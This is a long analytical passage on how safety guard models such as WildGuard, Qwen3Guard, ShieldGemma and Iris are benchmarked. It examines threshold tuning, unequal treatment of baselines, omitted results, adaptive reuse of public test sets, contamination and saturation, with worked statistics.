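A new guard's developers usually know it far better than they know the baselines. They may spend weeks tuning its settings but run the baselines with their default settings. If so, part of the new guard's lead comes from the extra tuning.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that can be used to estimate how much the choice of threshold affects a score. Its guard model gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100. The paper tests the guard on its own benchmark, FlexBench, which has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses that human annotators sorted into five levels of severity. Drawing the line between safe and harmful at different levels gives a strict, a moderate and a loose definition of harm. The guard has default thresholds for these definitions, taken from its scoring guidelines. Choosing thresholds on a separate validation set instead raised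 average F1 by about 1.5 points without changing the model, from 80.3 to 81.8 on prompts and from 78.7 to 80.3 on responses.

Ding and colleagues gave the open baselines the same kind of tuning on FlexBench, but on public benchmarks they tuned only FlexGuard's threshold, wherever a validation set existed, and used the baselines' ordinary verdicts. They report an average of 88.3 for FlexGuard on responses, against 87.6 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. That 0.7-point lead is smaller than the gain from tuning on FlexBench. The six scores in FlexGuard's row also average 87.6, not 88.3, so the two guards are tied by the paper's own numbers.

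Baseline tuning can also go wrong. WildGuard's F1 on FlexBench responses is 66.67 under the strict definition, 54.55 under the moderate one and 74.61 under the loose one. Half of the responses are harmful under the strict definition and 37.5% under the moderate one, so flagging every response would give exactly the strict and moderate scores above. The thresholds tuned for those two definitions apparently made WildGuard flag everything. The moderate threshold cannot have been the best available, because the loose one would have scored at least 56.8 under the moderate definition. Readers told only that the baselines were tuned would not suspect this problem.

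Several papers put some effort into setting up the baselines, but less than they put into their own guard. *PGuard* sets its own thresholds on held-out validation data and runs most baselines at their default settings, but tunes two that have no official settings. *YuFeng-XGuard* uses a threshold of 0.5 for its guard on prompts and 0.8 on responses, and its method description doesn't explain the difference. It also compares its guard with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which needs a written policy, and uses the standards behind its own guard's training data as that policy. This gives both models the same standards, but the benchmarks' labels follow other policies, and gpt-oss-safeguard might have done better with those.

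Unequal treatment can also favor the baseline. Rao and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-4 and kept the best. If they compared the prompts on the test data, GPT-4's scores are slightly too high. Suppose a team tries five equally good prompts on the running example, where F1 has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the five scores have a correlation of 0.8 because items that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under the others. On average, the best of the five will score about 1.1 points above its true F1. WildGuard's published lead over GPT-4 on WildGuardTest prompts was 1.0 point, so a bias of that size would mean the real lead was about twice as large.

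Rao and colleagues also added a test to help baselines that detect harmful responses but not refusals. A refusal to a harmless request is not harmful, so such a model cannot recognize it. When the researchers counted only harmful prompts, WildGuard's lead over the best open baseline in detecting refusals fell from 15.5 points to 4.2. They also gave WildGuard an advantage by comparing several base models and choosing the top performer, though they note that the margins were small. The published numbers are not enough to tell whether these choices helped the baselines or WildGuard more.

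### Limiting the choice

The usual remedy is to choose settings on separate data, called a validation set. A setting can still score best there by luck, but that advantage doesn't carry over to the test set because the chance variation in the two sets is unrelated. Cross-validation serves the same purpose when there are too few items to set some aside.

Choosing Qwen3Guard's modes on separate data would not have changed much, however. The modes' scores differ so widely on ToxicChat, Aegis and OpenAI's set that a modest validation sample from each would almost certainly have led to the same choices. The average would still be close to 90.0, and each baseline would still have only one setting. Validation data prevents researchers from exploiting noise, but the comparison is fair only if every model can be adapted in the same way.

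A stricter alternative is to allow no adaptation to individual benchmarks. *OwlSight* (2026), which introduces a monitor for models' written reasoning, compares it with four guard models whose answers are in a different format. Before the evaluation, its developers fixed the rules for translating those answers, and they did not adjust the rules for any benchmark. This stops researchers from picking the rule that helps their model, although a fixed rule can still suit one baseline badly. A dated public plan would let outsiders confirm that the rules came before the results.

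When several options are reasonable at each step of an analysis, researchers can run every combination and report how often the conclusion holds. *Transect* (2026) traces this method to a 2016 paper by Sara Steegen and colleagues, who called it multiverse analysis. A small version comparing Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard on English prompts uses two collections of benchmarks and three ways of handling the modes, which gives six combinations. Qwen3Guard leads only in the two that use the better mode for each benchmark.

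*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports how an analysis choice affected its own evaluation of eight language models. The researchers had measured some combinations of prompt and model more than once and could defend two rules for handling the repeats. Switching rules changed the reported results for four of the eight models and would have changed a sentence in the conclusions. By resampling the prompts, they also found that the data could identify the least reproducible model but not the most reproducible one.

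Running every combination also exposes failures that don't appear in a table of best results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applied this approach to a published study that used language models to classify text. One of the models failed completely in 36 cases because of poor training settings. According to the paper, published studies rarely document such failures because researchers normally report only the best configuration. An older, simpler method performed about as well as several of the deep learning models.

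Someone still has to decide which options are defensible, and the share of combinations that a model wins is not the probability that it is better. Three nearly identical analyses should not count as three pieces of evidence. The method works best as a warning that a result depends on a particular choice. If a model leads under only one way of handling an ambiguous label, the paper should report this next to the claim.

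Comparing classifiers at a fixed false positive rate removes most of the freedom to choose thresholds after seeing the results. In Ovalle and colleagues' results for Qwen3Guard, the strict and loose modes have default F1 scores of 78.4 and 64.0 on requests, a gap of 14.4 points. At a 5% false positive rate, they catch 43.2% and 47.1% of harmful requests, which puts the loose mode slightly ahead. Most of the F1 gap came from the modes' different thresholds.

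The method needs a score for each item, not just a verdict, and it needs safe items, which SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts lack. Researchers must also still choose the false-alarm limit. Iris's 32-point lead over DeepSeek on requests at a 5% limit shrinks to 1.3 points at 10%, where Iris catches 88.6% and DeepSeek 87.3%. DeepSeek's ordinary verdicts flag 8.6% of safe requests, so only the 5% limit requires a much stricter threshold. Ovalle and colleagues report results at both limits, but only the 5% result is in the abstract. This evidence favors Iris for a team that can review one false alarm for every 20 safe requests. For a team that can review one in ten, the two models are almost equal on requests, and cost may matter more.

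## Do papers leave out unfavorable results?

A results table can also mislead because of the rows and columns it lacks. A missing result can have any of three explanations, and each takes different evidence to establish:

- The researchers never ran the comparison. Anyone with access to both models can run it later and see how it would have come out, but not why the researchers skipped it.
- They ran it and did not publish the result. Only traces from inside the project can show this, such as evaluation logs, an earlier draft, a dated plan that lists the benchmark, or a remark in the paper itself.
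- They published the result but left it out of the abstract. Reading the whole paper is enough to find it.

Skipping a comparison is also selective reporting if the researchers expected an unfavorable result, but their expectation is even harder to detect than an unpublished score.

### Six papers compared

The table below covers six papers. Four were discussed earlier: Llama Guard (Inan and colleagues), WildGuard (Rao and colleagues), *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team) and Iris (Ovalle and colleagues). The other two are *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google's guard, and OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which covers two open models that read a written policy and reason about it before labeling a text.

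The entries describe what accompanies each paper's main results. Scores are F1 × 100, except for Llama Guard's AUPRC.

| Guard | Intervals or tests | Repeated runs | Reason for benchmarks and baselines | Threshold | A published loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | None | None | Public sets test adaptation to other harm categories | None needed for AUPRC; 0.5 in appendix | 0.847 against 0.856 for OpenAI's service on OpenAI's set |
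| WildGuard | None | None | Own set adds disguised requests and refusals; no reason for each public set | Written verdict | 75.4 against 76.8 for MD-Judge on WildGuardTest responses |
| ShieldGemma | None | None | None for the two public sets | Best F1 on the test data | 69.4 (9B version) against 70.8 for WildGuard on ToxicChat |
| Qwen3Guard | None | None | Benchmarks mostly follow WildGuard's; none for baselines | Better of two modes in averages | 93.7 against 94.7 for WildGuard on XSTest responses |
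| gpt-oss-safeguard | One gap called not significant, without figures | None | None | Written verdict | 79.9 (20b version) against 81.0 for GPT-5 on ToxicChat |
| Iris | No intervals; thresholds rechecked on 20 random splits | None | Only models that accept a policy, on public sets | 0.5, plus limits of 5% and 10% false alarms | 81.6 against 81.9 for Shieldstral on unfiltered public requests |

These six papers are not a representative sample, because they come from well-funded developers and most became standard baselines. None gives a confidence interval for its main results. Even if the six were a random sample, this would only show, with about 95% confidence, that more than about 61% of such papers omit these intervals (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05).

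All six papers publish at least one loss, so none of these teams simply deleted every unfavorable result. They may still have deleted some.

The threshold column also shows unequal treatment of baselines. Zeng and colleagues report the 9B ShieldGemma's "optimal" F1, the highest at any threshold, but score WildGuard only on its ordinary verdicts. ShieldGemma leads by 4.3 points on average across two public sets. Lenin and colleagues estimate that separate thresholds add about three points, which suggests that much of this lead could come from the threshold.

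Zeng and colleagues write that they reported the best F1 at any threshold for every model with probabilities. But their F1 for OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat is 0.254, exactly the score that Rao and colleagues had published for the service's ordinary verdicts, and they also report an AUPRC of 0.588. If 0.254 were the best F1 at any threshold, precision at recall r could not exceed 0.254r / (2r − 0.254), and the AUPRC could not exceed about 0.32. The F1 and AUPRC probably came from different papers, and an optimal F1 for the service would have been much higher.

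### Losses outside the abstract

According to the abstract of the Llama Guard paper, the model's performance on the two public sets "matches or exceeds" that of existing tools. On OpenAI's set, Llama Guard scored 0.009 below OpenAI's tool. "Matches" seems fair for a gap that small on 1,680 prompts, and adding two to four examples per category to the instructions raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872, above OpenAI's.

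WildGuard's abstract claims the best performance among open models on all three tasks (detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals). The main text acknowledges a single exception, a loss to MD-Judge. That is the only exception in the averages, but at least one open baseline beat WildGuard on three of the four public response sets. BeaverDam, a classifier trained on the BeaverTails data, led by 5.5 points on BeaverTails and 7.9 on SafeRLHF.

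The abstract also gives two improvements as percentages that are not comparable. The "26.4%" for refusal detection is a relative gain, from 70.1 to 88.6, or 18.5 points. The baseline is the only open model built to detect refusals, although another open baseline scored higher, at 73.1. The "3.9%" over GPT-4 is a difference in points, 85.5 against 81.6, on prompts that disguise a harmful request. The abstract does not mention that GPT-4 led on direct prompts, 93.4 to 91.7.

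Zeng and colleagues go further in their main text, writing that all three sizes of ShieldGemma outperform all baselines. In their table, WildGuard beats two of the three sizes on ToxicChat. The claim holds for averages, and readers can check it against the table. This is the least serious kind of omission, though it matters to anyone who chooses a guard model from abstracts.

### Results without figures

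OpenAI gives a rare direct sign of unpublished results. In a section on limitations, it says it has seen classifiers trained on "tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples" outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no scores and does not name the classifiers or the kinds of content. It recommends considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

OpenAI deserves credit for making this admission voluntarily. But a buyer deciding whether to label 30,000 examples needs to know how large the gain is.

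Every baseline in OpenAI's classification tables is another OpenAI model. One of them, an internal model called Safety Reasoner, beats the released models on the company's hardest test, where a text counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy supplied. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 43.2%. OpenAI presents both released models as better than GPT-5 but does not report the number of texts, so readers cannot compute confidence intervals. If we compared the smaller model with GPT-5 and exactly one of the two was correct on 20% of texts, detecting a true gap of 0.4 percentage points with 80% power would take about 98,000 texts.

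Scores published elsewhere allow a partial comparison with trained classifiers. On ToxicChat, the two larger versions of Qwen3Guard score 82.8 in loose mode, above every model in OpenAI's table, where the best is Safety Reasoner at 81.3. In strict mode, they score only about 69. The runs also used different instructions, so the comparison supports OpenAI's remark but doesn't establish the size of the advantage.

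A classifier's score can depend heavily on the policy it is given. OpenAI tested both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard on its own moderation set, using internal safety policies that its report does not reproduce, and each scored 82.9. When Ovalle and colleagues ran the models on the same set with Iris's policy, the smaller one scored 72.0 and the larger one 61.9. Neither result is wrong, but outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's test without its policies.

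There is also evidence of openness. Rao and colleagues could have omitted the other base models they tried for WildGuard, but they report all five in an appendix. One of them, Tulu 2, beat the chosen model in six of nine columns and would have beaten MD-Judge on WildGuardTest responses (78.7 to 76.8), but only the chosen model had a higher average than GPT-4 on the public response sets (82.4 to 82.0). The team would have had to give up one favorable claim with either model, and the appendix lets readers see that tradeoff.

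### Comparisons that others ran later

Zeng and colleagues tested ShieldGemma on two public sets. The Qwen Team later published scores on those and on four others that already existed when the ShieldGemma paper came out:

| Benchmark | In the ShieldGemma paper | ShieldGemma 9B | WildGuard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Yes | 82.1 | 72.1 | +10.0 |
| ToxicChat | Yes | 69.4 | 70.8 | −1.4 |
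| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 83.7 | 99.5 | −15.8 |
| Aegis | No | 70.3 | 89.4 | −19.1 |
| WildGuardTest | No | 54.2 | 88.9 | −34.7 |
| HarmBench | No | 60.6 | 98.9 | −38.3 |

Of the six sets, the paper includes the two on which ShieldGemma does best relative to WildGuard. Choosing two at random would give this pair with a probability of 1 in 15 (p ≈ 0.07). Even this p-value overstates the evidence, because the idea for the test came from the same scores.

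Google's researchers may also have chosen these two public sets innocently, following Inan and colleagues, who had used exactly the same two for Llama Guard seven months earlier. The other benchmarks include harms outside ShieldGemma's four categories, and WildGuard's training data came from the same process as WildGuardTest. ShieldGemma's scores on the first two sets also match its best-threshold results, an advantage it may not have had on the other four. The table is strong evidence that two benchmarks gave an incomplete picture of the model, but it only weakly supports the claim that anyone hid the other results.

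Leaving out a baseline can have a similar effect. The Qwen Team adopted most of Rao and colleagues' benchmarks, but of the models they tested, it included only WildGuard. One of the omitted models, BeaverDam, has published scores of 89.9 on BeaverTails and 72.1 on SafeRLHF, higher than Qwen3Guard's best of 86.6 and 70.5. Including it would have reduced Qwen3Guard's first places from eight of 14 to six. The scores seem comparable, since both teams report identical results for WildGuard on these two benchmarks. The Qwen Team could reasonably have left BeaverDam out because it was trained on BeaverTails and scored only 58.4 on HarmBench responses, but the report doesn't give these reasons.

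Ovalle and colleagues say they left Qwen3Guard out of the public benchmarks because it cannot follow Iris's policy. That makes sense for the versions they filtered to fit the policy, but less sense for the original sets, where every model is scored against the benchmarks' own labels and Iris has a fixed policy too. Qwen3Guard's published scores on the same four request sets average 86.0 in strict mode and 87.0 in loose mode, compared with 81.6 for Iris.

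Qwen3Guard's lead over Iris comes almost entirely from HarmBench, where Iris scores 77.4 and Qwen3Guard scores 98.5 or 100. Iris scores lower there largely because its policy doesn't cover many of the prompts. On the other three sets, Iris averages 83.0 and Qwen3Guard 81.3 or 83.1. Including Qwen3Guard would have changed the winner on the original request sets, but it wouldn't have shown that Qwen3Guard is the better classifier for Iris's intended users.

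### Can anyone estimate what is missing?

Suppose a new guard performs the same on average as its main rival. Its lead varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points, and its developers publish only the benchmarks on which it wins. If the leads follow a normal distribution, the published leads will average 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

A different guard might have a true average lead of 2.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.8, and its developers might publish every result. If they test it on seven benchmarks, it will win all seven about half the time. A reader who sees seven wins averaging 2.4 points therefore has little basis for telling whether the improvement is real and fully reported or useless and selectively reported.

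The economist James Heckman's selection model tries to separate the two by estimating both the scores and the chance of publication. In its simplest form,

average published lead = true average lead + ρ × σ × λ

σ is the standard deviation of the leads, and ρ is the correlation between a benchmark's lead and the unexplained part of the decision to publish it. λ depends on the share published and is 0.80 when that share is half. If σ is 3 points, the bias is 2.4 points when ρ is 1, 1.2 points when ρ is 0.5, and zero when publication is unrelated to the result.

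ρ is hard to estimate because the data don't include unpublished leads. A convincing estimate needs a variable that affects whether a result is published but not the result itself. The cost of running a benchmark is one candidate, but expensive benchmarks may also have longer or harder items, which affect the models differently. Without such a variable, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a few benchmarks provide far too little data to check that assumption.

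Another approach is to predict the missing scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a model to 1,324 scores from 179 general-purpose AI models on 38 benchmarks, only about 19% of the possible combinations. Each AI model gets one number for capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

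In principle, this could help detect selective reporting. It would be suspicious if the scores developers chose to publish were consistently higher than predictions based on independent tests. Some independent scores are available because Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the work, ran five of the benchmarks itself.

But a surprisingly high score may also reflect a real strength. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which they read as weak evidence of specialization. If a developer whose models were especially good at coding published only coding scores, the fit would overestimate their overall capability, because it uses only the available scores.

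Safety classifiers fit this formula especially poorly. If the slopes are positive, the more capable of two models should lead on every benchmark. But ShieldGemma leads WildGuard by 10.0 points on OpenAI's set and trails it by 34.7 points on WildGuardTest, and the formula can't produce both results with one capability number per model. Differences in policy would therefore look much like selective reporting under this formula.

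For guards with open weights, running the missing tests is simpler and more convincing than using either model. The four benchmarks absent from the ShieldGemma paper contain only about 2,400 prompts. Outsiders can pick missing combinations of guard and benchmark at random, run them, and compare the results with the published ones. They cannot do this for Safety Reasoner, or for the trained classifiers that OpenAI mentions without giving their scores.

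## Do public test sets stay valid when everyone reuses them?

Outsiders who run a missing comparison still test on the same public items as everyone else. Developers have seen many published scores on sets such as ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, so they build new guards knowing which earlier choices did well there. This is adaptive reuse, and it can happen without anyone cheating or training on test items. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a guard, keeps the one that scores best on a public benchmark, and starts the next round from that version. The team carries forward both real improvement and luck with those particular items.

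### How fast reuse can spoil a test set

If the models are fixed before anyone sees a score, reuse does little damage. For k models and n items, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

so the error grows like the square root of log k over n. With 446 items, the size of XSTest-Resp, the limit is 6.4 points for one model, 9.6 for 100 models and 12.0 for 10,000.

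The formula no longer holds when developers build models using earlier scores. The error can then grow like the square root of k over n, which is far faster. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook, demonstrate this with classifiers that have no skill at all. A slightly stronger version of their construction goes like this:

1. Create k classifiers that label every item by tossing a coin.
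2. Score each one on the test set.
3. Keep a classifier if it got at least half of the items right. Otherwise, flip all its verdicts.
4. Let the k resulting classifiers vote on each item.

(Hardt and Recht discard the below-average classifiers instead of flipping them, which wastes half of the information.)

A coin-tossing classifier's accuracy on n items has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After step 3 every accuracy is at least 50%, and the average is about 0.40/√n above it. On 446 items that is a lead of only 1.9 points, but the vote adds up many such leads. On any one item, the expected number of correct votes exceeds half by 0.40k/√n, and the standard deviation of that number is √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives

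accuracy of the vote ≈ Φ(0.80 × √(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. With 100 classifiers, the vote scores about 65% on 446 items and about 58% on 1,699, roughly the number of labeled prompts in WildGuardTest. The votes on an item are independent, so the binomial distribution can replace the normal approximation, and it gives the same rounded figures. On new items the vote would be right half of the time. Its 15-point error on the smaller set is well outside the 9.6-point limit for 100 models fixed in advance.

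Developers commonly combine models that scored well on a benchmark, but they start with a good model rather than coin tosses, which changes the arithmetic. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) suggests counting only the items whose labels are still uncertain. Suppose a guard's labels are certain for 401 of the 446 items and only guesses for the other 45. If the developer varies the guesses on those 45 items 100 times and takes the vote, about 40 of them will be right instead of 22 or 23. That adds nearly four points of accuracy without any added skill. By comparison, WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on this set was about one point.

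### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Both of these methods limit what developers learn from each score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose Thresholdout. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can query the test set only through this procedure:

1. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as 0.04, and a budget of corrections, and adds some random noise to the tolerance.
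2. A developer submits a classifier, and the procedure computes its accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than the tolerance (with fresh noise added), the developer receives the training accuracy and learns almost nothing about the test set.
4. If they differ by more, the developer receives the test accuracy with noise added. The budget falls by one, and the procedure draws new noise for the tolerance.
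5. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single test item can influence the answers, a property called differential privacy, so a model built from those answers can't depend much on the quirks of particular items.

Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst reusing a test set on artificial data, with 10,000 training items, 10,000 test items and 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. With an ordinary test set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst got a valid estimate, and still found a good classifier when the researchers made 20 attributes weakly informative.

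The formal guarantee requires many more test items. By the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, it takes about 5.5 million items to ensure with 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within five points of the truth, with a budget of one correction. Dwork and colleagues say they do not intend the theorem's values for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings. The experiment still used several times as many items as any human-labeled safety benchmark discussed here.

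The Ladder is a simpler method that Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for competition leaderboards, where only the best score so far matters. When a new submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard posts its score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so competitors can't learn from small fluctuations. With k submissions and n test items, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however competitors use the feedback. This expression grows very slowly with k, but it is already about 0.29 for 100 submissions and 446 items, so the guarantee means little on a set that small.

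The Ladder did better in experiments than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When they ran a voting attack like the one above on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed within what chance would produce for random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, and only sixth and eighth place swapped among the top ten on the final leaderboard.

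The Ladder protects a leaderboard from repeated attempts, but it doesn't establish that a new leader is better, because its margin of one standard error corresponds to a significance level of only about 0.15. If GPT-4 had held the record on XSTest-Resp with 13 errors, the Ladder would have posted WildGuard's five-response lead, which exceeds one standard error no matter how much the two models' errors overlap.

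It also works less well when many teams each get their own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Guard developers are in a similar position because each learns from its own scores.

Another option is to replace the test set once it has been used too often. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a system that signals when a replacement is due. By the paper's formulas, measuring one model's accuracy to within five points takes 738 items. Giving each of ten successive models a new test set takes about 1,200 items per set, or 12,000 altogether. The system can cut that total by up to a factor of ten by reusing each set until its statistical guarantee runs out.

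All three methods assume that developers can't see the labels. The public safety sets come with their labels, so these methods could only protect hidden test sets.

### Why older benchmarks held up

The theory describes the worst case, and researchers once thought competitions came close to it. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork and colleagues, cites Kaggle as "clear evidence" that reuse leads to overfitting, but later evidence suggests otherwise.

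Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part decides the winner. Overfitting to the public part would make public scores higher than private ones, but in most competitions the two matched closely. Even among the best submissions, any effect of overfitting was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

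The exceptions are more worrying for safety benchmarks. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of them to non-random splits or very small test sets. One competition had 400 public and 100 private items, and another had 209 of each. Chance could explain some of the gaps between public and private scores. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two scores on 209 items each has a standard error of about four points, and similar submissions would all shift in the same direction. These cases don't prove that reuse caused the gaps, but they offer little reassurance about small test sets.

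Researchers collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard sets of labeled photographs, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Hardt and Recht report that every model was less accurate on the new images, but the models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. On CIFAR-10, newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, although adaptive overfitting should have made them lose more because they had had more opportunity to adapt to the old set. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from small differences between the old and new images. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting researchers had found.

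The evidence from automated tuning is similar but less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of searches over model settings. Flexible models were most prone to overfitting when the search used a single validation split. Repeated cross-validation reduced the problem considerably.

Researchers have offered several explanations for why the worst case is rare:

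- **Similar models.** Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Testing a model that closely resembles earlier ones reveals little new about the test set.
- **Many classes.** ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet gained about three points after 5,000 queries.
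- **Attention to records.** Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder.

### What carries over to safety benchmarks

Model similarity probably extends to safety classifiers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young found that Qwen3Guard was 2.5 points more accurate than WildGuard on 1,445 prompts, a difference of at most 37 prompts, with p < 0.001 on McNemar's test. A difference that small can be that significant only if exactly one of the guards was right on no more than 125 prompts. The two were therefore both right or both wrong on at least 91% of the prompts, compared with 73% if their errors had been independent. This is only one pair of guards, but it fits the pattern that Mania and colleagues found.

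Safety test sets lack the protection that many classes give against overfitting through reuse, because they have only two labels. Feldman and colleagues' ImageNet attack worked best when they narrowed each image down to its two most likely labels, the same number a safety benchmark starts with.

The size of the test set matters even more. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test 257,397 models, fixed in advance, on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still have 95% confidence that every score is within one point of its true value. On 1,699 prompts, the 95% interval for a single guard with 90% accuracy is ±1.4 points. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) expresses little concern about models fixed in advance because machine learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand items, but none of the human-labeled safety sets discussed so far is that large.

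Focusing on record scores gives reused test sets only a little protection, because guard papers claim first place on leads of a few tenths of a point and publish every score, including those that didn't set a record.

The Kaggle results suggest that adaptive reuse is unlikely to have inflated guards' scores by ten points. But Kaggle's best submissions could have had a bias of one point, which is enough to decide many of the rankings in guard papers. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a benchmark's reliability depends on how often and in what way researchers have used its test set. For guards, the published tables give only a minimum count of these uses, since developers may test many versions before publishing one.

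### Contamination and saturation

Contamination can look like adaptive reuse. A model is contaminated if its training data includes test items or close copies of them. Such a model can score too high the first time anyone tests it, even if its developers have never seen an earlier score. Contamination also affects models unequally, depending on their training data, so it can change rankings more easily than an advantage that all developers share.

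Training on other items from the same source as the test set, as Mo and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3 on GuardZoo, can raise a score sharply even if the training data contains no copies of test items. But the gain may not carry over to a different benchmark.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them, though their scores may still be valid. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is an example. Hardt and Recht write that the best models get all but a few odd digits right, so researchers widely consider the set too easy. Mania and colleagues report that other researchers recovered 50,000 digits left out of the standard test set, tested models on them, and found no overfitting.

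SimpleSafetyTests can no longer separate most of the models in the Qwen report, and HarmBench is nearly as saturated. On the 239 HarmBench prompts, Qwen3Guard in loose mode scores 98.5 (seven missed prompts), PolyGuard 98.7 (six) and WildGuard 98.9 (five).

A benchmark with disputed labels can saturate well below 100. On WildGuardTest prompts, Qwen3Guard in strict mode and WildGuard both score 88.9, and PolyGuard scores 88.1. The guards may have similar weaknesses, or their scores may be close to the highest the labels allow. More testing on the same labels can't settle this, but relabeling a random sample could.

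### Ten guards on old and new prompts

Young's study offers the most direct evidence on whether guards' scores on public test sets hold up on new prompts. It tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public data sets and 145 written for the study. Young used more careful statistics than most guard papers, computing confidence intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples, comparing guards with McNemar's test, and applying a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version was the most accurate, at 85.3% (interval 83.4 to 87.1), followed by WildGuard at 82.8% (80.8 to 84.8) and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 at 81.0% (78.9 to 83.0). Qwen3Guard's lead over each of the other nine was significant.

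Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests in the abstract that benchmark results "may be misleading due to training data contamination" and recommends judging guards primarily by how well they generalize.

Chance can't explain a fall of this size. Qwen3Guard got 49 of the 145 new prompts right, and the Wilson interval for that share is 27% to 42%. The new prompts come in nine categories, and prompts in the same category may be similarly hard. But a correlation of 0.1 within categories would only widen the margin of error from about 8 points to about 14.

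The two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and safe prompts. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 800 (62%) are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones (93%). These figures assume 510 safe prompts across both sets, which is the total given in the study's composition table, although the table's entries add up to 610. The published accuracies fit 510, and a later table of errors also lists 510 safe prompts. The most likely explanation is that the composition table includes 100 safe prompts from one public source that were not in the test. The two tables also divide 700 harmful prompts differently between two sources, but this doesn't affect the totals.

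A guard that misses most harmful prompts but rarely flags safe ones will therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stays the same. The table below separates this effect from the rest of the fall in accuracy for the nine guards whose results Young reports by set. The derived columns assume that each guard handles safe prompts equally well in both sets. Since the new set has only ten safe prompts, this assumption can shift recall on that set by at most about seven points. Falls are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

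| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Fall | Fall due to mix | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 0 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 2 | 84 | 38 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 13 | 49 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 14 | 49 | 23 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 2 | 83 | 44 |
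| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 20 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 24 | 22 | 19 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 2 | 59 | 50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 5 | 50 | 48 |

(WildGuard's figures are approximate, because no whole number of prompts out of 145 comes to 41.5%.)

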